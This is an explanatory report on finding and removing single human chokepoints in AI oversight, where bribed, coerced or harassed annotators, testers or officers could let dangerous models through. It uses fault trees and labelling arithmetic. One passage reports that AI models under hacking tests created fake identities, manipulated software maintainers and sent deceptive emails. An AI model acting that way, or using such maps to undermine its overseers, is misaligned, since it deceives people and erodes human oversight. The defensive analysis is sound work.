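# Single human chokepoints in AI oversight and evaluation: how to find them, rate their exposure and remove them

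## What counts as a single human chokepoint, and where people sit in the pipeline

Many people work on a large AI model before and after its public release. They compare its answers during training, try to make it misbehave, judge whether it has become dangerous, approve its release and look into reports of misuse. This work is usually called human oversight. Software now does much of it, but oversight still "bottoms out in human judgement" (*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, 2026).

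Most research on human oversight is about how well people do it, including whether they notice faults, understand what they see and have enough time. Much less is about whether someone else could deliberately make them do it badly. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argue in *Secure human oversight of AI* that oversight creates a "new attack surface", meaning more points at which an attacker can reach an AI system. If one person's decision is final, an attacker who controls that person doesn't need to tamper with the software.

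### Chokepoints and the two errors

A chokepoint is a point in a process where one person's call, right or wrong, settles the outcome because nobody else can or will correct it. The "or will" matters. Ten people may have the authority to reopen a decision, but if none of them ever looks, the original decision stands. So whether someone sits at a chokepoint depends on what happens around them at least as much as on their rank. (Where two people would have to fail together there is no chokepoint, though the pair is still worth knowing about; it is an example of what engineers call a cut set.)

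The person at a chokepoint can make two kinds of error. A false pass lets a dangerous model, output or change through, and a wrongful stop blocks an acceptable one. The same person can be decisive for one error and irrelevant to the other. Before a rocket launch, for example, every station answers in turn, and one "no-go" holds the rocket. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to illustrate real authority to stop. The rule makes each controller a chokepoint for a wrongful stop, because one who says "no-go" out of confusion, or for money, can hold the rocket alone. But a mistaken "go" leads to a launch only if every other controller also says "go".

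A veto rule protects against false passes only to the extent that the people with vetoes are checking for the same danger. The stations watch different things. If only the fuel station can see a fuel leak, the other controllers' approval is no evidence about the leak, and a false "go" from the fuel station lets it through.

In the opposite arrangement, a reviewer might be allowed to close a misuse alert alone but need a colleague's agreement to suspend an account. That reviewer could single-handedly cause a false pass but not a wrongful stop. Whether someone is a chokepoint therefore depends on which error is being considered.

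### One model, from training to use

This section uses Larch, an invented model built by an invented company, as its example. It also describes real companies' practices where public information exists.

Larch first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. It then goes through preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The company pays annotators, often through a contractor, to label or rank model outputs. An annotator reads two answers to the same question and records which is better, producing a preference label. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such labels to predict which answer a person would prefer and to express that prediction as a score. Further training then adjusts Larch so that its answers score higher.

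An annotator therefore never edits Larch directly, and a single bad label is only one of a great many. The employee who writes the annotators' instructions, or who decides whose labels to throw out, may have more influence than any annotator. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that most of the data for this stage comes from private sources, so tampering with it generally requires insider access, although outsiders can try to game the thumbs-up ratings that ordinary users give. They also think companies probably vet this data less strictly than text from the public internet, because companies expect attackers on the internet and may underestimate the threat from their own insiders.

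Next, red-teamers, who may be employees or outside specialists, attack or probe Larch to find dangerous behaviour before others do. OpenAI sorts its outside testing into three forms: independent evaluations in areas such as biosecurity, reviews of the company's own test methods, and probing by subject-matter experts, who try the model on real tasks from their field. At Larch's company, a virologist spends three days asking the model about pathogens and writes two pages on how far it got. She has no authority to block anything. But if she misses a dangerous ability, or finds it and keeps quiet, perhaps nobody else tested for that ability, and the result is a false pass. A false alarm from her would be less likely to hold up a release, since colleagues would want to reproduce the finding first.

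Her two pages go to the staff who judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a company has said it will take further precautions. One example is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. Test scores inform the judgement but don't settle it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's tests as proxies and the final determination as in part a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. It adds that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out, which leads to some unnecessary precautions but fewer models wrongly judged to be under the threshold. At Larch's company, four people weigh the scores against the virologist's notes, and one of them writes the summary.

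The summary goes to the officers who make the release decision, the final approval to deploy a model inside the company or to the public. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, internal experts draft a risk report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on the resulting deployment plans. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. AI agents have taken over much of the research and engineering at these companies, but not yet the release decision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) concludes from public sources that senior people and committees still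 make consequential go/no-go decisions, though it expects companies to begin delegating those too.

Larch is now in public use. Automated classifiers flag suspicious conversations, users send in complaints, and a reviewer decides whether to close the case, act on the account or call in an investigator. OpenAI lists human review and investigations among its tools for this stage. Outsiders mostly have to guess how much any reviewer sees, but there are figures for a related job, monitoring the AI agents that Anthropic runs internally. Pistillo and colleagues combine Anthropic's disclosures and find that automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Software filters and summarises these, and people read about 50, or one in 2,000. The ratio for public misuse could be quite different. If the arrangement is similar, though, a bribed reviewer could affect only the few cases they receive,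 while the person who sets the filter affects all the rest.

### Power with and without a signature

Some chokepoints, but not all, are the people who sign off on decisions. These people have formal power, which a rule or policy gives to a named role, as it does to the two Anthropic officers. Formal power is the easiest kind to find because companies publish it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an identifiable person on record for every consequential decision, so that someone can answer for it afterwards. The case for accountability is good, but a briber could use the same record to work out whom to approach. Their proposal partly addresses this risk by keeping the names of those who challenged a decision with an independent supervisor and out of the public summary.

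Practical power belongs to people whose word others follow. The staff member who wrote the Larch summary has no vote on the release, but if the officers read only that summary, an hour before the meeting, its author has more or less made the decision. OpenAI's advisory group may be in a similar position. By OpenAI's account, the group reviews the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can overrule it, but if leadership hardly ever did, the chokepoint might be whoever drafts the group's recommendation. Practical power can also sit much earlier in the pipeline, because an officer cannot weigh an incident that somebody classed as minor two months before. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run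 and which incidents to class as minor.

One person can also hold power by default, because nobody else has the skill, the clearance or the time to decide. For example, OpenAI acknowledges that people without access to classified information cannot fully study nuclear weapons development, so fewer people can check an assessor's conclusion. Short deadlines have a similar effect. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes testers who sometimes get days with a model instead of weeks, and who often share a single access point with a usage cap. If only one of them reaches a topic before the deadline, nobody else's finding is available to check theirs against. This kind of power does not appear on an organisation chart, and it can pass to someone else when a colleague goes on leave.

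The reverse also happens, when someone must sign off on a decision but has no real power over it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight", meaning arrangements that keep the appearance of human control while losing the substance. It proposes testing reviewers' power directly, for instance by setting a minimum time for safety-critical reviews and making sure that reviewers can access the primary evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises a related problem. Google DeepMind had argued that its models could not scheme dangerously against it, and the argument relied on human oversight of AI systems being at least as strong as oversight of employees. One of the review's counter-cases is that this baseline was "asserted, not demonstrated". Anyone who maps chokepoints from policy documents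 alone will have the same problem, because those documents can assert that oversight exists without demonstrating it.

### Bribery, harassment and coercion

These are working definitions; legal definitions differ from country to country. Bribery is offering or giving a person something valuable, usually money but possibly a job or a favour, to make them decide against their duty. Coercion is threatening harm to a person's body, family, livelihood or reputation to make them decide in a particular way. Blackmail is one form of coercion. Harassment is repeated hostile conduct towards a person that frightens them or wears them down, with or without a demand. A harasser may get what they want because a reviewer becomes timid, or quits and leaves the work to someone less able.

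Coercion and bribery undermine different conditions for effective oversight. Ditz and colleagues start from four such conditions: the overseer must understand the system well enough, be able to intervene, control their own actions, and have the right intentions. Coercion undermines self-control, because someone else now determines what the overseer does, while bribery undermines intentions. A coerced reviewer still wants to do the job properly and might welcome a safe way to report the threat, whereas a bribed reviewer has a reason to hide the bribe. Harassment fits the scheme less neatly, but it could plausibly weaken both self-control, through exhaustion, and motivation, by making working life miserable.

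Pressure on a reviewer is different from honest error, even when the damage is identical. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) explains that American security agencies define insider risk broadly enough to include harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". That breadth is right for deciding whether a chokepoint exists, since a tired reviewer and a bribed one can let the same model through, but it is misleading for judging how safe the chokepoint is. Honest mistakes fall roughly at random, and a company can estimate their rate by rechecking a sample of old decisions. People who pressure a reviewer choose which decision to influence, so a reviewer with a 99 per cent record may be wrong in the one case that somebody paid for.

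Lawful criticism is different again, even when it is harsh or unfair. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some outside evaluators over their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has taken a strong interest in AI risk. Publicly arguing that a reviewer is biased is one way outsiders hold reviewers to account. It becomes harassment when it involves a campaign of threats or intimidation against a person.

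A reviewer who owns shares in the company, or whose partner works there, has a conflict of interest that gives them a reason to be lenient even if no attacker pressures them. Anthropic's policy bars its external reviewing organisations from holding a financial interest in the company. It bars the individual reviewers and their superiors from having either a financial interest or close personal relationships there. These rules are worth having, but they don't protect a reviewer without such ties from threats.

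Banerjee and Aarne rank the likely attackers on the integrity of AI systems. Their main concern is secret tampering with models, but the ranking is a reasonable starting point for working out who might pressure a reviewer. They put states first. They rate insiders as moderately likely and single out executives, who can often override security controls and influence internal reviews, so pressure on a reviewer may well come from senior management. They doubt that criminals seeking money would attack AI systems this way, because ransomware and theft pay better. That seems right for corrupting a whole model, but less so for corrupting one alert reviewer, whose silence could keep a profitable fraud running. A competitor might want a rival's release delayed, an activist might want it stopped altogether, and someone who has bet on the release date could want either. The only reason given here to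 suspect these last three groups is that they have a motive.

AI agents posing as people are a less speculative worry than they were a year ago, and a reviewer can no longer assume that a plausible stranger online is a person. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access on and some safeguards off. It recorded 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, manipulated software maintainers there and sent deceptive emails. The researchers could not tell how far the models understood that any of it was real. The targets were software maintainers, not evaluators, and nobody reported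 a bribe or a threat.

### The state of public knowledge

In December 2026, one search of research preprints and one of the open web found no map of single human chokepoints published by any AI company, and no confirmed case of a bribed or coerced evaluator at a leading one. Neither search covered news archives, so this is weak evidence that no such case exists. Even if such maps and cases existed, they would probably not be public, because a company would hesitate to publish a map that could serve as a list of targets, and a reviewer who took a bribe would not disclose it. Ditz and colleagues call the security perspective on human oversight "critically missing", and their threat model describes a generic oversight system rather than any particular company's.

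Outsiders may soon get a closer look at these companies. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four AI safety and research organisations would work with it as "embedded assessors". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers replied that the pilot fell well short of the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. For now, outsiders have to start from the published frameworks, which give fair detail on who signs but much less on who drafts the summary or how many people could fill in for that person.

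## Drawing the map: how to find decisions that rest on one person

A map of chokepoints has to show whose wrong answer would get through, which an organisation chart does not. Reliability engineers can find such weak points with a fault tree. The analyst starts from one unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of smaller events that would cause it. Fault trees were popular in American aerospace and missile programmes by the mid-1960s, according to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a manual written for NASA. The smaller events are usually equipment failures, such as stuck valves and dead batteries, but here they are people giving wrong answers. This is a smaller change than it may seem, because the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, already recommends the same kind of logic for deliberate sabotage at nuclear sites.

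### Working backwards from the bad outcome

The first step is to name the outcome precisely enough that someone could check afterwards whether it had happened. One example is "the company releases a model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon, without the precautions its own policy requires". "The review fails" would be too vague. Stamatelatos and colleagues call this outcome the top event, and warn that analysts get it wrong "a surprising number of times", having never checked it with the person whose decision the analysis was meant to inform. A wrongful stop needs its own top event, such as "the company shelves a model that meets its policy".

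The next step is to list every human decision that leads to that outcome. The NASA manual advises analysts to "think small" and look only for the immediate cause, then for the immediate cause of that. If no water comes out of a tap, for example, an analyst should check the tap before blaming the water company. The immediate cause of a bad release is the signature that approved it. The signature follows a panel's vote, the vote rests on a summary, the summary rests on a tester's notes, and the notes depend on somebody's choice of what to test. An analyst who jumps from the signature to the tester will miss the panel and whoever wrote the summary.

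How far back to go is a matter of judgement. The choice of outer boundary determines how comprehensive the analysis is, as Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) point out in *Fault Tree Handbook*, an earlier manual from the US nuclear regulator. An AI company that stops at its own payroll will miss many annotators and some red-teamers, because they work for contractors. AI reviewers belong on the list too. Pistillo and colleagues argue that organisations should treat an AI model with authorised access as a possible insider threat. The entry for such a model should also name whoever can change its instructions.

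For each decision, the map should list who makes it, who can overrule it, who else sees the raw evidence and who stands in during an absence. The entry on raw evidence often matters most, as with the officers who read only the Larch summary. The map should include people's names as well as job titles. Stamatelatos and colleagues explain that if one component appears in a fault tree under two names, the calculation can count a single failure as two. Similarly, if the head of evaluations is also acting chair of the review panel, a chart that lists only job titles will show one safeguard as two.

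At this stage, good character is not a reason to leave someone off the map, even if they would never take a bribe. The IAEA's procedure is to list every act of sabotage that could cause serious harm before assessing whether any real attacker could carry it out, so the list stays valid when the threat changes.

The remaining steps are to build one fault tree for false passes and another for wrongful stops, list the cut sets of each, and mark those that contain only one person.

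### Gates and cut sets

A fault tree joins events through gates. At an OR gate, any one of the inputs is enough to cause the event above. An AND gate needs all of them, and a combination gate needs some number of them, as when three votes out of five carry a decision. For two events A and B, the probabilities are:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

If A and B are independent, the last term is simply P(B), so two events with a 2 per cent chance each have a 0.04 per cent chance of happening together. If B always follows A, the chance of both is still 2 per cent and the second safeguard is worth nothing. For a combination gate that needs at least k of n independent events, each with probability p, the formula adds up the chances of exactly k, exactly k + 1 and so on up to n:

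P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n.

A minimal cut set is a group of events that together cause the top event, with no member to spare: take one out and the rest are no longer enough. Once the analyst has listed them all, a good approximation to the probability of the top event is the sum of the cut sets' own probabilities:

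P(top event) ≈ P(M₁) + P(M₂) + …

Each P(M) is the product of the probabilities of the events in that cut set. The sum is slightly too high, but Stamatelatos and colleagues consider it accurate to within about 10 per cent when the individual probabilities are below 0.1.

Bribery and coercion fit this method awkwardly. The NASA manual advises against modelling errors of commission, in which someone does a wrong thing instead of omitting a right one, because the range of possible wrong actions is almost unlimited and their probabilities are hard to assess. The range is less of a problem in an approval process, where the only reviewer actions that matter are passing, blocking, keeping quiet and misreporting. But nobody has a reliable rate at which AI reviewers take bribes or give in to threats, so any probability on the map is an assumption. The cut sets don't depend on these probabilities.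 Treating events as independent is also an assumption, and the IAEA warns that events which are independent from a safety point of view may all result from the same attack.

### An invented example with ten people

Suppose the invented company behind Larch reorganises its biology review before its next model, so that ten people now take part. One red-teamer tests for dangerous biological abilities. A lead reads her notes and writes a summary. A panel of five, appointed by one manager, reads only the summary and decides by majority whether the model can be released. Two officers must then both sign. Either can refuse, but they sign whatever the panel passes, and they cannot release a model the panel has stopped. If the panel stops a model, the product team can appeal to the board, which goes back to the raw results. Nobody hears appeals against an officer's refusal.

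The first case is a false pass, in which the new model is dangerous but is approved anyway. The top of the tree is an OR gate, so any one of four events is enough to cause a false pass: the red-teamer hides what she found, the lead leaves it out, the manager appoints a compliant panel, or at least three of the five panel members vote the wrong way. The officers' signatures appear in the tree only as a "house event", the engineering term for an event that is normally expected to happen.

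The tree has thirteen minimal cut sets. Ten are the possible trios of panel members. The other three contain one person each: the red-teamer, the lead and the manager who appoints the panel. Neither officer is among them, although the release form may name only the officers.

Now assume that each person has an independent 2 per cent chance of being compromised. The panel branch contributes very little:

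P(three or more of five) = 10(0.02)³(0.98)² + 5(0.02)⁴(0.98) + (0.02)⁵ ≈ 0.00008

P(false pass) = 1 − (0.98)³ × (1 − 0.00008) ≈ 0.059

So about 5.9 per cent of dangerous models get through, or roughly one in seventeen. A larger panel would leave that figure where it is. What helps is to pair each of the three with an independent colleague. Two red-teamers test and report separately, two leads write their own summaries from the notes, and two managers must agree on every panel member. A false pass at any of these points now requires both people to fail, which has a chance of 0.02², or 0.0004:

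P(false pass) = 1 − (1 − 0.0004)³ × (1 − 0.00008) ≈ 0.0013

Adding three people has cut the chance from 5.9 to 0.13 per cent. The result depends on the details of the release rules. If the two officers could jointly release a model over the panel's objection, they would form another pair, and the chance would be 0.17 per cent.

Now suppose the model is acceptable, so any stop is wrongful. Either officer can block it alone, so there are two cut sets of one and the chance of a wrongful stop is 1 − 0.98², or about 4 per cent. A false alarm from anyone else must also get past the board, which the example assumes does its job. The second signature therefore makes this design worse, because it nearly doubles the chance of a wrongful stop and adds no protection against false passes, since both officers follow the panel.

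Cut sets show who can cause the outcome alone. Birnbaum importance, a standard measure in reliability engineering, shows how much each person matters:

Importance of person i = P(top event, if i is compromised) − P(top event, if i is sound)

For the red-teamer this is 1 − 0.04, or 0.96. A panel member matters only when the red-teamer, the lead and the manager are all sound and exactly two of the other four members have gone wrong, so the figure for each member is about 0.002.

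| Role | People | Importance for a false pass | Importance for a wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teamer | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Lead who writes the summary | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Manager who appoints the panel | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Panel member | 5 | 0.002 each | 0 |
| Officer | 2 | 0 | 0.98 each |

After pairing, each of the three people at the top of the table has an importance for false passes of only 0.02. Teaching material from NTNU, a Norwegian technical university, describes this importance as the probability that a component is critical. A component is critical when its state decides whether the system works, which is nearly the definition of a chokepoint.

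Haugen and Rausand note in *Risk Assessment* that the measure ignores how likely the component itself is to fail, which some may regard as a weakness. It probably is one for components such as pumps, but it is rather useful for people who might be bribed, because the measure isolates what the briber would gain by succeeding and leaves the chance of success as a separate question.

An analyst who is unwilling to guess at probabilities can instead count the combinations in which each person is decisive. For any one person, the other seven who affect false passes can be sound or compromised in 128 combinations. The red-teamer is decisive in 16 of these and a panel member in 6. The gap is much narrower than in the table because counting treats every colleague as equally likely to be sound or compromised.

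### People the organisation chart leaves out

The manager in the example picks the reviewers but never looks at the model or votes on it, which makes the role easy to miss. The person in that role may not be a manager. A scheduler at a contractor who decides which red-teamer gets the biology work is also picking a reviewer, and so is anyone who decides not to renew a difficult red-teamer's contract.

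Someone also decides how the question is worded. Five honest experts with weak test results might answer "no" to "Has the model crossed the threshold?", which leads to a release, and also "no" to "Can we rule out that it has?", which leads to more precautions. Definitions can have the same effect. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found that the safety case relied on the term "severe harm" without defining it. The reviewers had to supply a definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. At a company, whoever writes that definition could decide a close case before any evidence arrives.

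In the example, the lead summarises the evidence, but a process can contain several people who do this, including whoever picks the charts for a slide deck or takes the minutes. Someone else sets the deadline, which limits how much testing gets done. Vesely and colleagues remark that in ordinary life "decisions are forced on us by time" and seldom wait for complete knowledge. A manager who allows three days for a ten-day test has decided that most of it won't happen, perhaps without mentioning safety.

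The administrators of the labelling and evaluation tools are probably the hardest to spot, because their work looks like maintenance. But a labelling platform's administrator may be able to reassign tasks, and the engineer who maintains the test software may be able to change how it calculates a score. Stamatelatos and colleagues list miscalibrated equipment among the human errors worth modelling, and always give an error its own place in the tree if it can disable two or more components at once. Two red-teamers who rely on the same faulty scoring script are not independent, even if the company keeps them apart.

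A single change can do great damage. The DeepMind review cites two examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Ordinary controls missed both mistakes, and someone acting deliberately could use the same route.

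### Checking the map against records

A map drawn from policies shows how the process is supposed to work, which may differ from how it works in practice. Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest two checks for fault trees that also work well here. The first is to confirm that each of the smallest cut sets leads to the top event. The second is to see whether the tree contains failures that have already happened.

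Counting overruled decisions is a good way to begin. If a director can reverse a reviewer's decisions but has not done so in two hundred cases, the reviewer may be excellent or the director may never look. Access logs can help tell these apart, since they show whether the director opened the raw results before approving. Logs also show who changed the test code or the annotators' instructions, and whether anybody checked the change.

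An equally revealing check is to find out who made the decisions while a key reviewer was on holiday. If the work was put on hold, there was no stand-in. If a colleague covered, whoever is drawing the map should check that the colleague had the skill and system access to disagree with what they were given.

Interviews work better when they cover one recent decision rather than the process in general. The interviewer asks each person separately what would have happened if they had written the opposite. Anyone who answers "nothing, someone would have caught it" should be able to name that person, who should agree that they would have caught it.

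The IAEA has staff from safety, security, design and operations walk through a plant to verify the analysis. Similarly, an AI company can have a mixed team follow one finished release from the tester's notes to the final signature. A team is better than a lone analyst, who might miss a lot and could also leave a friend off the map. The team should then work forwards as well, asking what would follow if each person named gave the most damaging answer they could.

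A very low estimated probability of failure is a reason to check the map again. The NASA manual treats a probability of one in a billion or lower as fictitious, a sign that the analyst has missed likelier routes to failure. Six independent reviewers, each with a 2 per cent chance of failing, would produce a figure well below that if all six had to fail. The map also goes out of date when people's roles change, and a resignation can create a new chokepoint overnight.

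### Who holds the map, and what an auditor can ask for

Anyone who obtained the finished map of the ten-person review would know which three people to approach for a false pass. The IAEA treats the equivalent nuclear documents as sensitive and restricts them to people who need to know. It also calls for trustworthiness checks on the walkdown team and recommends keeping security information separate from information about the plant's condition. An AI company could similarly store the map of roles separately from the key that links roles to names, though in a small team the roles alone may identify people.

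The best people to keep the map are two or more members of security or internal audit who do not appear on it. Preferably, they should not report to anyone who does, but the chief executive will be on most such maps, so a board committee should receive its own copy directly. Each person at a chokepoint should know about their own position without seeing everyone else's.

Secrecy can also become an excuse for doing nothing. Early in the Apollo programme, the calculated chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back was unacceptably low. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that this result discouraged NASA from further quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. An executive who dislikes what the map shows could similarly withhold it and cite security as the reason.

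An outside auditor makes this harder. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers identify their own routes to harm and compare them with the developer's, and an auditor can do the same with chokepoints before opening the company's map. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on that review and still could not tell whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to deploy the model. The auditor should therefore first ask the company to state which decisions the map covers and who uses it. The auditor can then reasonably ask for both fault trees with their cut sets, the complete file on a few past decisions the auditor selects, the number of reversals, the absence records for the same period, and the current permissions and change logs for the labelling and evaluation tools.

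Almost none of this requires names. The company can replace them with codes, as long as the auditor can confirm that no two codes belong to the same person.

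## Annotators: how far one labeller can move a model

Annotators outnumber everyone else on a map of chokepoints. Most of them can do little damage alone, because each supplies only a small part of the labels. The exceptions depend on how many people label each item and how much of the work one person does. (Whether low pay or leaked personal data makes an annotator easier to reach is a separate matter.)

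### Who labelled what

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to produce training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, to save money. Contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time.

Anthropic relied on even fewer people. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80 per cent of the project's data, an average of 4 per cent each. The researchers vetted these workers by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, guessing that good writers would also be good judges, and did not filter anyone on label quality. When the researchers later labelled some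 of the same comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

In a companion project, crowdworkers were asked to provoke harmful answers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 50 of the 324 people made some 80 per cent of the 38,961 attacks. At each turn the attacker also picked the more harmful of two answers, and many of these picks were later used to train the model that scored harmlessness. The same person therefore chose the topic, drew out the answers and labelled them. The researchers let the crowdworkers decide what "harmful" meant, and were unsure whether those who asked for bomb-making instructions knew enough to judge the replies. Controlling for the busiest workers did not significantly change the main results. This is reassuring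 about averages, but it is weak evidence about rare topics that only one or two people covered.

Newer public datasets often have more labels per item. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company Nvidia, has three to five labels on each of about 40,000 items. More than 6,400 people supplied them, an average of some 20 to 30 labels per person. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, has 3,516 annotations on 1,350 pairs of answers, or 2.6 per pair, with 78 per cent agreement on which answer is better. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) has the most per item of the three, with 25 labels for each of 500 comparisons.

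Agreement figures from different datasets are hard to compare. Nvidia's weighted kappa is 0.89, which is very high on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But Wang and colleagues calculated it after keeping only the three labels on each item that agreed most and dropping items where even those three were far apart. MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts label every item, keeps all four labels. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that MultiPref's two experts disagreed on 50.1 per cent of items.

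Single labels are still used. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref for a training experiment but kept only one label in four, to "simulate typical RLHF data collection" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Sometimes outsiders can't tell how concentrated the labelling was. Jha tried to include HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset, but the published version has only combined scores and no record of who gave them.

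Much less is public about the labels behind current commercial models. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which scores the company's disclosures around Claude 4, records that Anthropic uses internal teams and various outside vendors but does not name the vendors. Anthropic also does not publish its current labelling instructions. Readers cannot work out from such disclosures how many people label an item, so an auditor would have to ask.

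### When one annotator matters

Suppose the invented company behind Larch collects 100,000 comparisons with one label each, and its annotators are right 80 per cent of the time. One annotator supplies 200 of the labels, or 0.2 per cent. If all 200 are wrong, the total number of wrong labels rises from about 20,000 to about 20,160, which nobody would notice.

Now suppose that 500 of the comparisons concern one dangerous subject, and that all 200 of this person's labels are among them, making up 40 per cent. The other 300 labels contain about 60 honest mistakes, so about 260 of the 500 are wrong, or 52 per cent. A reward model trained only on these 500 would tend to prefer the worse answer, though a real one also learns from the rest of the data, which might soften the effect. Such a concentration can easily arise by accident, because the narrower the subject, the fewer people qualify to label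 it. Nvidia, for example, required relevant degrees for its science items.

The 80 per cent figure is a reasonable assumption. Two independent annotators who are each right 80 per cent of the time would agree on 68 per cent of two-way choices (0.8² + 0.2²), slightly less often than OpenAI's contractors did. Not every disagreement is a mistake, though. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and picked the same answer only 68 per cent of the time. Matters of taste may have no right answer to corrupt, but there usually is a right answer about whether a response would help someone make a weapon.

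Extra labels help a good deal. With three independent annotators and a majority vote, an item comes out wrong if at least two of them err:

P(wrong, all honest) = 3(0.2)²(0.8) + (0.2)³ ≈ 0.10

If one of the three always gives the wrong answer, the item comes out wrong unless both of the others are right:

P(wrong, one corrupted) = 1 − (0.8)² = 0.36

The table gives the chance of a wrong result when annotators are 80 per cent accurate and when harder items reduce their accuracy to 60 per cent.

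| Labels per item | All honest (80% right) | One corrupted (80% right) | All honest (60% right) | One corrupted (60% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| 3 | 10% | 36% | 35% | 64% |
| 5 | 6% | 18% | 32% | 52% |

Labelling everything three times would triple the cost. Labelling only the dangerous slice three times takes 1,000 extra labels, or 1 per cent of the total, and cuts the slice's error from 52 to 21 per cent even if the corrupted annotator still works on 200 of the items. The right-hand columns show worse results. On hard items, one corrupted annotator among five makes the majority wrong slightly more often than right. Even on the easier items, a second corrupted annotator removes most of the benefit, because two corrupted annotators always outvote the third in a group of three and make the majority wrong 49 per cent of the time in a group of five.

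Majority votes among real labellers probably help less than these formulas suggest, since people tend to make mistakes on the same items. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that taking the most common label of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. If the researchers' answers are treated as correct and labellers' mistakes are independent, agreement should have reached 81 per cent.

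Checking overall results can miss a bad subset of labels. Jha looked at the MultiPref items on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2 per cent of these items, yet both groups' labels produced the same ranking of six AI models. But Jha estimates that there was a 28 per cent chance of at least one of the six changing places, and that a change would be almost certain with twenty models.

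### Annotators who misreport on purpose

The corrupted annotator in the arithmetic simply answers wrongly. An annotator who understood the training could choose answers for their effect on the finished model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. In its model, each of k labellers has a different idea of a good answer, and the developer wants the system that satisfies them best on average. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can get a system they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do.

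Two recent methods for combining diverse preferences are provably not strategyproof. With one of them, a single labeller who strategically misreports their preferences can, in the worst case, make a system almost worthless to people it could have satisfied well.

With k labellers, a fully strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, or a fifth if there are five labellers. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, under which any strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Always following one voter would make that labeller a chokepoint by design, and the result could be terrible for everyone else. Choosing between two fixed options fails whenever nobody likes either of them.

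Their remedy settles for approximate strategyproofness and adds some assumptions, including that a labeller's preferences are a weighted sum of known features of the answer. The method estimates each labeller's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. It then picks the system that does best under the most pessimistic reading of what remains uncertain. A median limits what one extreme labeller can do, because moving an extreme value further out leaves the middle where it was. With d features and n labels from each person, and leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the possible answers, the guarantees are:

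gain from misreporting ≤ √(d/n)

loss in average satisfaction ≤ √(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The term √(d/k) arises because a median is not an average, and it shrinks only with more labellers, not with more labels per person. Four times as many labellers halve this term but quadruple the other one, unless each person also supplies sixteen times as many labels. Halving the first term without raising the second therefore takes 64 times as many labels in total. Both terms are upper limits on the loss, and the real loss could be much smaller.

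The result is only partly useful against bribery. It guarantees that a labeller can gain little from the finished system's behaviour by misreporting. A bribed annotator, however, gains money and may not care what the system does. Taking the median would still limit one such person's influence, but not that of a group large enough to contain the middle value.

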